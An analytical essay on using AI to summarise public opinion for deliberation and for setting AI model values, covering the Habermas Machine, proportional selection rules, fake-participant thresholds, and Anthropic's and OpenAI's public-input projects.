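Some deliberations need one statement that everybody can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, a system that Google DeepMind built for this purpose and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the study's virtual citizens' assembly, British participants discussed public policy in groups of four or five.

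In the procedure Revel and Pénigaud describe, each person writes an opinion in private, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model, trained on rankings that participants made earlier, predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines these rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the drafts in pairs. A draft wins if more people prefer it than prefer the other draft in each of its pairings, and adding near-copies of a draft doesn't change the outcome. The participants then rank the four best drafts themselves, write criticisms of the winner, and repeat the process once.

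The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, finding them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after a mediated discussion, but not after simply reading one another's opinions.

The voting rule itself does not protect a minority. In a group of five, three people who prefer the same draft to all the others can decide the result. The other two depend on the model to include their view, or on the criticism round to add it if the model leaves it out. In generative social choice, by contrast, two people out of five could claim a statement of their own on a list of three, since the threshold would be 5 / 3, rounded up to two.

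The Habermas Machine has a different advantage in that its participants see the drafts and vote on them, whereas Fish and colleagues' original 100 participants never saw the statements written on their behalf. Revel and Pénigaud argue that both systems should help people understand what they share and where they differ, but not produce binding decisions. This seems right, particularly where a model has predicted the votes.

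### Six selection rules compared

In February 2026, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compared six ways of choosing from existing comments. The main data came from Remesh, a platform where participants answer open questions and vote on some of the other answers. Between 105 and 307 Americans had answered each of six questions about protests. On two of the questions, more than 20 per cent of people approved none of five randomly chosen comments. The table shows how the rules performed on these harder questions.

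| Rule | What it selects | People left unrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Comments with the most approvals | Similar to random choice, or worse |
| Bridging | Comments with the highest approval in the political group that likes them least | Fewer than engagement, usually more than the three rules below |
| Justified representation | Comments that cover people who have none yet | Far fewer, even on very short lists |
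| Balanced justified representation | The same, with an equal number of people per comment | Far fewer, even on very short lists |
| DiverseBJR | The same, avoiding near-duplicates | Usually fewest on lists of two or three |
| Diversity | Comments that cover the range of voting patterns | Sometimes fewest on longer lists |

The rules based on justified representation succeed partly by design, because they choose comments that cover as many unrepresented people as possible and the measure counts the people left out. It is more informative that they did little worse on other measures. Their comments had about as much support across political groups as those chosen for engagement, and their short lists contained less repetition.

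Bridging can also select an opinion that very few people hold. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats who each agree entirely with their own side, except that one person from each party shares an unusual opinion. That opinion has the best cross-party support, so the rule selects it as representative of all 200.

Remesh doesn't ask everyone to vote on everything, so most of the votes in the main data are predictions, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent. The findings also held in a second dataset, from the Habermas Machine study. Its votes are complete, but its groups had only five people and five opinions, so there was little need for a selection rule. The researchers also devised DiverseBJR themselves, and they don't prove that a list meeting its definition always exists.

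### Groups below the threshold

In the abortion trial, the algorithm's list left out a statement that abortion should be a crime in every case, which GPT-4o's own list included. The five people whom the algorithm's list could have served better all preferred this statement. Five people in 100 are only a quarter of the threshold, so the rules allowed the omission, but it is still a serious gap for readers who want to know the full range of opinion on abortion.

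A longer list lowers the threshold of support, and a word limit lowers it further for views that can be stated briefly. Neither helps someone whose view no one else shares, even if it is important, because voting rules count supporters, just as keyword tallies count mentions.

Spare places can help small groups, depending on the algorithm. In the high street example, the simple version sets aside all 72 supporters of the plan after choosing one statement of praise, which leaves room for the shopkeepers. Aziz and colleagues also describe a version that sets aside at most 20 supporters per statement, so that large groups get several places. It would choose three statements of praise, then one about permits. The last place would go to a fourth statement of praise, because 12 supporters of the plan would remain and only eight shopkeepers.

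### Fake participants

Under the simple version, a single fake participant with an invented complaint would also get a place on the council's list, because two places are still free after praise, permits and deliveries. The version that protects large groups would keep that person out, just as it keeps out the shopkeepers.

A determined forger can go further and claim a place by right. Fake participants also increase the total, so with n genuine participants and k places, a forger needs f fakes such that

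f ≥ (n + f) / k, or f ≥ n / (k − 1)

For the council's list, that is 100 / 4 = 25 fakes. They bring the total to 125 participants and raise the threshold to 25, so the 20 residents who want permits lose their guarantee. Fewer fakes may be enough if the genuine participants are divided. For example, under the version that limits supporters per statement, nine fakes would win the last place because the competing groups are each smaller, with eight shopkeepers and six remaining supporters of the plan.

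The seller of the blender with 97 honest reviews would have to buy 25 reviews at $19.37 each, about $484 in total, to get one statement in five. This protects much better against paid reviews than giving every view equal space, where one paid review was enough. The word limit weakens that protection, because seven fake guests could claim six words of a 100-word hotel summary and, by raising the total number of guests to 107, reduce the ill guests' claim from six words to five.

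If fake participants make up less than 1 / k of the total, or 20 per cent for five statements, they can't reach the threshold by themselves. If at most 10 of 100 participants are fake, any statement with 20 supporters has at least ten real ones. Keeping fakes below such limits is realistic for a recruited panel or a citizens' assembly, but much less realistic for an open web form, where someone can use a language model to submit hundreds of responses that are worded differently but all agree.

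Fish and colleagues warn that their process isn't yet ready for important decisions, partly because participants could plant instructions for the model. As a safeguard, they suggest letting participants vote on the finished list and on one another's statements, and adopting the list only if no participant's statement reveals a violation. This would catch many of the model's errors and some planted instructions without relying on the model's predictions, although fake participants could vote too.

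## Using opinion summaries to set the values of AI systems

Some AI developers now use summaries of public opinion to set the rules that a language model follows in every conversation. These rules are harder to correct case by case than a single council decision. A council that publishes a poor summary of residents' opinions can still go back to the original responses before it closes the high street.

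Developers' own staff have mostly chosen these rules. Anthropic concedes in *Collective Constitutional AI* that it plays an "outsized role" in selecting the values of its Claude models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the position that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. In the academic paper on Anthropic's project, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe a growing consensus that developers shouldn't decide alone.

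In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026), only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. But 43 per cent trusted independent experts, so people who distrust the companies don't necessarily want rules based on public opinion.

Public bodies want summaries because consultations bring in more comments than officials can easily read. AI developers soon have the same problem when they ask the public what values their systems should have. Anthropic's own list had 58 principles, and when it asked roughly 1,000 people for suggestions, they sent in 1,127.

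### Three meanings of "pluralistic"

Researchers call a model pluralistic if it reflects the values of many different people. This can mean at least three things, according to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024). Suppose 60 per cent of a country supports assisted dying, 30 per cent opposes it and 10 per cent would allow it only for terminal illness.

A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable positions in each answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.) A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the population would, so if about 60% of people supported assisted dying, about 60% of its answers would too. A steerable model can answer from the point of view a user requests, such as a Catholic or a secular one.

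Each kind of pluralism needs something different from a summary of public opinion. Overton pluralism needs a complete list of views, however few people hold them, and someone to decide which are reasonable. Distributional pluralism needs the accurate share of people who hold each view, much like proportional representation in a summary. A steerable model needs a detailed account of each perspective, including the rare ones, but hardly needs a combined summary.

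The developers' projects have mostly aimed instead for a single set of rules that most people accept. Those rules can still promote pluralism. One principle in Anthropic's public list favours balanced information that reflects all sides, which is close to Overton pluralism. OpenAI also offers users some personalization, and says that future work could define several default behaviours, each based on a different value system.

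### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model selects which of two responses better fits a principle, and training then favours responses like the one selected. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology, had members of the public write an alternative constitution.

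A survey company recruited about 1,000 Americans, aiming for a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. It invited only people who said they had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because in pilots without this filter, many people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The sample therefore represented only Americans who followed AI. People with little interest in AI may well want different rules for it. In the later YouGov survey, 70 per cent of people who didn't use AI worried about job losses, compared with 54 per cent of those who used it daily at work.

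The participants used Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. Software then sorted the participants into two groups based on how similarly they voted.

People condensed the statements in several steps. The Collective Intelligence Project removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, or that concerned product features rather than values. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. The two organizations then kept those that passed a threshold of agreement in both voting groups, removed further duplicates, merged similar ideas and rewrote the results in the form that the training method requires.

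Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, the moderators removed a proposal to bar people with criminal records from using AI, which may be a bad idea but isn't really a product feature. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with its choices. It is also unsure whether removing duplicates was right, since keeping them would have preserved more of the majority's emphasis. In Amazon's review summaries, by contrast, repetition gives a point more weight.

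The agreement threshold had a larger effect. It excluded unpopular ideas, such as that AI should never give advice, but it also excluded both sides of a real dispute. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual preferences, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Justified representation, by contrast, would guarantee a place to any large enough group. A model will still have to answer questions on which the two principles conflict, and the public constitution gives it no direct guidance on which should come first. The constitution's other principles or the model's earlier training will determine its answers instead.

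Anthropic was unusually thorough in its reporting, releasing the data from before and after processing, examples of excluded statements and an account of its judgement calls. An outsider can therefore trace a missing opinion to the step that removed it, which nobody can do for a Tripadvisor summary. The final text is in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

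The public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one small model on each. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less stereotype bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.

But on questions from national opinion surveys, the model trained on the public constitution generally gave answers less similar to Americans' than the model trained on the company's constitution did. This would be a failure if the aim were distributional pluralism. The participants had asked for balance, though, and a balanced answer may not resemble any person's answer to a survey.

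A participant's view could also get into the final text and still have little or no effect on the model. Anthropic used the same prompts to train both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI had asked around 1,000 people to review model behaviour and proposed rules. For the 2025 project, it recruited a similar number of people in 19 countries, with about a third of the people in the United States. Participants could write in their own language but had to be able to read English.

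These participants, who didn't read the Spec, each reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because people might disagree about the best response. For every prompt, they ranked four possible responses, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would give 50 per cent. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

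OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher recognized that participants cared about one conversation's indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But having a researcher read every response would not work for a much larger group.

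The automated method also tends to favour majorities. Suppose 70 participants prefer a frank answer and 30 prefer a cautious one. A single default can match at most 70 of them, so a method that searches for higher agreement will select the frank answer and count the other 30 as unavoidable error. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants for future research.

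OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants hadn't considered. For instance, someone ranking four answers to a political question isn't thinking about whether a rule based on that ranking would also allow targeted persuasion on a large scale. OpenAI adopted some changes, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible.

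This is a reasonable way to run a company, but it gives the public only an advisory role. OpenAI published the participants' data and the changes it had considered, so people can partly check its choices. It acknowledges that it didn't show participants the final proposals, and that they might not have recognized their intentions in them. Asking them would have been a fairly easy way to test the summary.

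### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic has since collected opinions from far more people. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews from one week in December 2025, when anyone with a Claude.ai account could take part. A version of Claude asked set questions and chose follow-ups based on the answers. The 80,508 participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages.

This was a study of hopes and fears, not a vote on rules, but it could still affect Claude. Anthropic says that the results inform how it builds the model, and it says in its privacy notice for the interviews that it will use the responses to improve its models and services.

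Here language models did nearly all the summarising. Claude sorted the interviews into categories and picked out quotes, while humans analysed the results and checked the quotes for identifying details. Each interviewee could be assigned only one main hope but any number of concerns.

That difference affected whether rare views were reported separately. The nine categories of hopes and the 1 per cent of people who expressed none add up to 99.9 per cent. This leaves almost no room for "other", so unusual hopes had to go under broader headings. Romantic connection with AI, for example, appears as 5 per cent of "personal transformation", or roughly 550 people. For concerns, Anthropic reported 13 main categories and also listed rarer ones, down to the 2 per cent of people who mentioned geopolitics. The same model read the same interviews in both cases, so the cause was the design of the categories.

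The figures also depend on what the model is told to look for. In the list of concerns, 27 per cent of people worried about unreliable AI. When Claude looked for substantive discussion of the problem anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37 per cent. Both may be correct, but someone who sees only the lower figure won't know that asking Claude a slightly different question would have added about 8,000 people.

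The interviewer may have influenced the answers too. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned family or free time only when Claude asked what they hoped productivity would let them do. A good human interviewer might ask the same question, but it still affected which category people ended up in. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment on immigration and tariffs with 2,243 US adults. Those interviewed by a chatbot gave more detailed answers, but explaining their reasons also seemed to polarize their opinions slightly.

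Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, object that Anthropic didn't disclose the instructions behind the follow-up questions. They also argue that an AI interviewer can collect data but can't reflect on how its own background shapes a conversation, as a good researcher would. The first objection is stronger, because readers can allow for an interviewer's influence only if they know its instructions. The second is weaker because many participants evidently told Claude about grief, illness and war without a human interviewer.

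Anthropic's YouGov survey, from about the same time, gives a very different impression of how common the same worries are.

| Worry | Claude users, in their own words | Americans, from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 14% | 52% |

The survey used a weighted sample of the US population, while the interviews drew on volunteers who already used Claude, but this probably explains less than half of the difference in results. Even among North American interviewees, only 25 per cent raised jobs and the economy, while 54 per cent of survey respondents who used AI daily at work were worried about job losses. Most of the gap presumably comes from the format, since people will tick a worry on a list that they wouldn't think to mention in an interview.

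The survey and the interviews also differed on people's hopes for AI. In the survey, 48 per cent of people put curing diseases among their top three hopes. In the interviews, which asked what AI would do "for you" if you had a magic wand, cures for disease were only part of a category that covered 9 per cent of people. A developer could cite the survey to show that people want medical research, or the interviews to show that they want help at work.

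### What carries over from reviews

Summaries of people's values are likely to omit rare opinions too, because these omissions result mostly from how systems condense text. The clearest evidence of a gap in how well summaries represent minority and other opinions comes from comments on tariffs and AI, not from product reviews. In the developers' projects, however, the largest known omissions came from rules that people chose, such as Anthropic's agreement threshold, so a better language model wouldn't have prevented them.

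Summaries of opinions about AI values are also likely to change the tone of what people wrote, since Alessa and colleagues found such changes in summaries of both news interviews and reviews. With values, the strength of a statement matters at least as much as whether it sounds positive. For example, if a participant writes that AI must never do something, a summary that mentions "concerns" about it turns a prohibition into a preference.

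People can make this change without help from a model. Anthropic's participants wrote statements such as "AI should not encourage racism". To fit the training method, the organizers combined this and two similar statements into an instruction to choose the response that "least encourages racism or sexism". If both available responses encourage racism, following the instruction means choosing the milder one, even though both violate the original statement.

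The findings on paid fake reviews are less likely to apply to a recruited panel, because fakes depend on profit and open access, and a forger can't easily arrange to be invited. Panels have their own problems, such as people who rush through a survey for the payment, and Anthropic had to remove some invalid participants. But careless answers don't all skew the results in the same direction, the way bought reviews do.

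The protection is weaker when anyone can join. In the Claude interviews, increasing the share of participants who mentioned a concern from 2 to 3 per cent would have taken about 830 fake interviews. That is a lot of work for a company promoting a product, but perhaps not for a government or lobby group that wants to influence a widely used model.

Where rules require consensus, fake participants could also block an opinion without planting one of their own. Suppose a statement needs 60 per cent support in each voting group, and 195 of the 300 people in one group approve it. Twenty-six fake participants who vote against the statement, but like the rest of that group on everything else, could bring its support there just below the threshold.

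### The missing outside check

People can discover that a summary of product reviews was wrong by checking the product. For example, if a summary calls a hotel spotless but guests keep falling ill, an inspector can test the kitchen. There is no similar test for whether an AI system should put liberty before the common good.

Organizers can check a summary's fidelity by comparing it with the source opinions or by asking participants whether it represents them. In Anthropic's project, participants voted on the original statements but not on the merged principles, so a second vote would have been useful. However, even a perfect record of individual opinions doesn't determine what the group wants.

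Revel and Pénigaud illustrate this with seven voters and three options. The options could be three rules for a chatbot that receives a political question: A, decline to take sides; B, argue both sides; and C, give an opinion. Four voters prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to B to A. If the rule with the most first choices wins, the chatbot follows A. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, B beats A by 9 points to 8. Both methods are reasonable, and no further fact about the seven voters shows which result is their true collective will.

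Product reviews also contain value judgements, since guests differ on whether a small hotel room matters. But a summary of reviews mainly helps individuals make their own choices, and a guest who disagrees with the majority can book another hotel. When a model has a single set of rules, people who disagree have to live with the result or use another model.

### Whether a summary can speak for the public

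In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue for using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, and deliberative polls, in which a random sample discusses an issue before answering questions, rarely exceed a few hundred because they need facilitators, venues and payments. Open consultations reach far more people, but most participants state their view without responding to anyone else's. Language models could prompt people to reflect, summarize thousands of contributions and moderate discussion at little extra cost per person.

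They say the evidence shows that the parts can work in carefully designed settings, but they don't claim that the whole approach already works reliably, and they accept that summaries underrepresent minorities. They also distinguish between finding agreement among statements that people wrote and having a model generate a consensus, which may replace deliberation instead of supporting it. By that standard, Anthropic's public constitution does fairly well, because it began with participants' own statements and votes. OpenAI's automated proposals do worse, because a model inferred general rules from rankings of particular answers.

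Sceptics fear that algorithms will impose their creators' values. One reply is that the real choice is between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed to hold people's attention. This is a fair answer for social media, but it is less convincing for setting a model's values, because a developer could also convene a citizens' assembly and have people write its report.

In March 2025, Revel and Pénigaud doubted that any such output expresses a collective will, because no such will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. They call the result of a poll, a vote or an AI summary a "reasonable representation", which responds to what people actually think and can help them understand one another, but is always fallible. They oppose binding uses because they see such a representation as a compass that suggests a direction. They also warn against using it to justify decisions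 that leaders have already made. The danger is greatest when a representation seems perfect, because those in power can then dismiss opponents by claiming that they are rejecting their own will.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Enríquez and colleagues also want to keep language models away from formal decisions. Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool that would help people reflect and then write a synthesis of their opinions, perhaps without predicting any votes. They would let the model do more of the writing but give the result less authority.

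Public input on an AI system's rules is awkward to treat as either a binding decision or general guidance. A constitution used in training is more like a binding decision, since the model applies it to people who never took part. A developer that treats public input only as advice, as OpenAI did, avoids claiming a mandate that a summary can't give, but its own staff still decide, which is the problem these projects set out to reduce. Giving the process to an independent body would also be difficult, because the team behind the public constitution doubted that it could have trained the models without close help from the method's developers.

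On balance, using opinion summaries as advice seems more defensible, as long as the developer takes responsibility for the final rules and doesn't present them as the public's choice. The developer could also let participants vote on the final wording, publish its reasons for rejecting each proposal it turns down, and repeat the exercise with a new sample and a different method of condensing. If a rule appears under one method but not another, the developer should say so.
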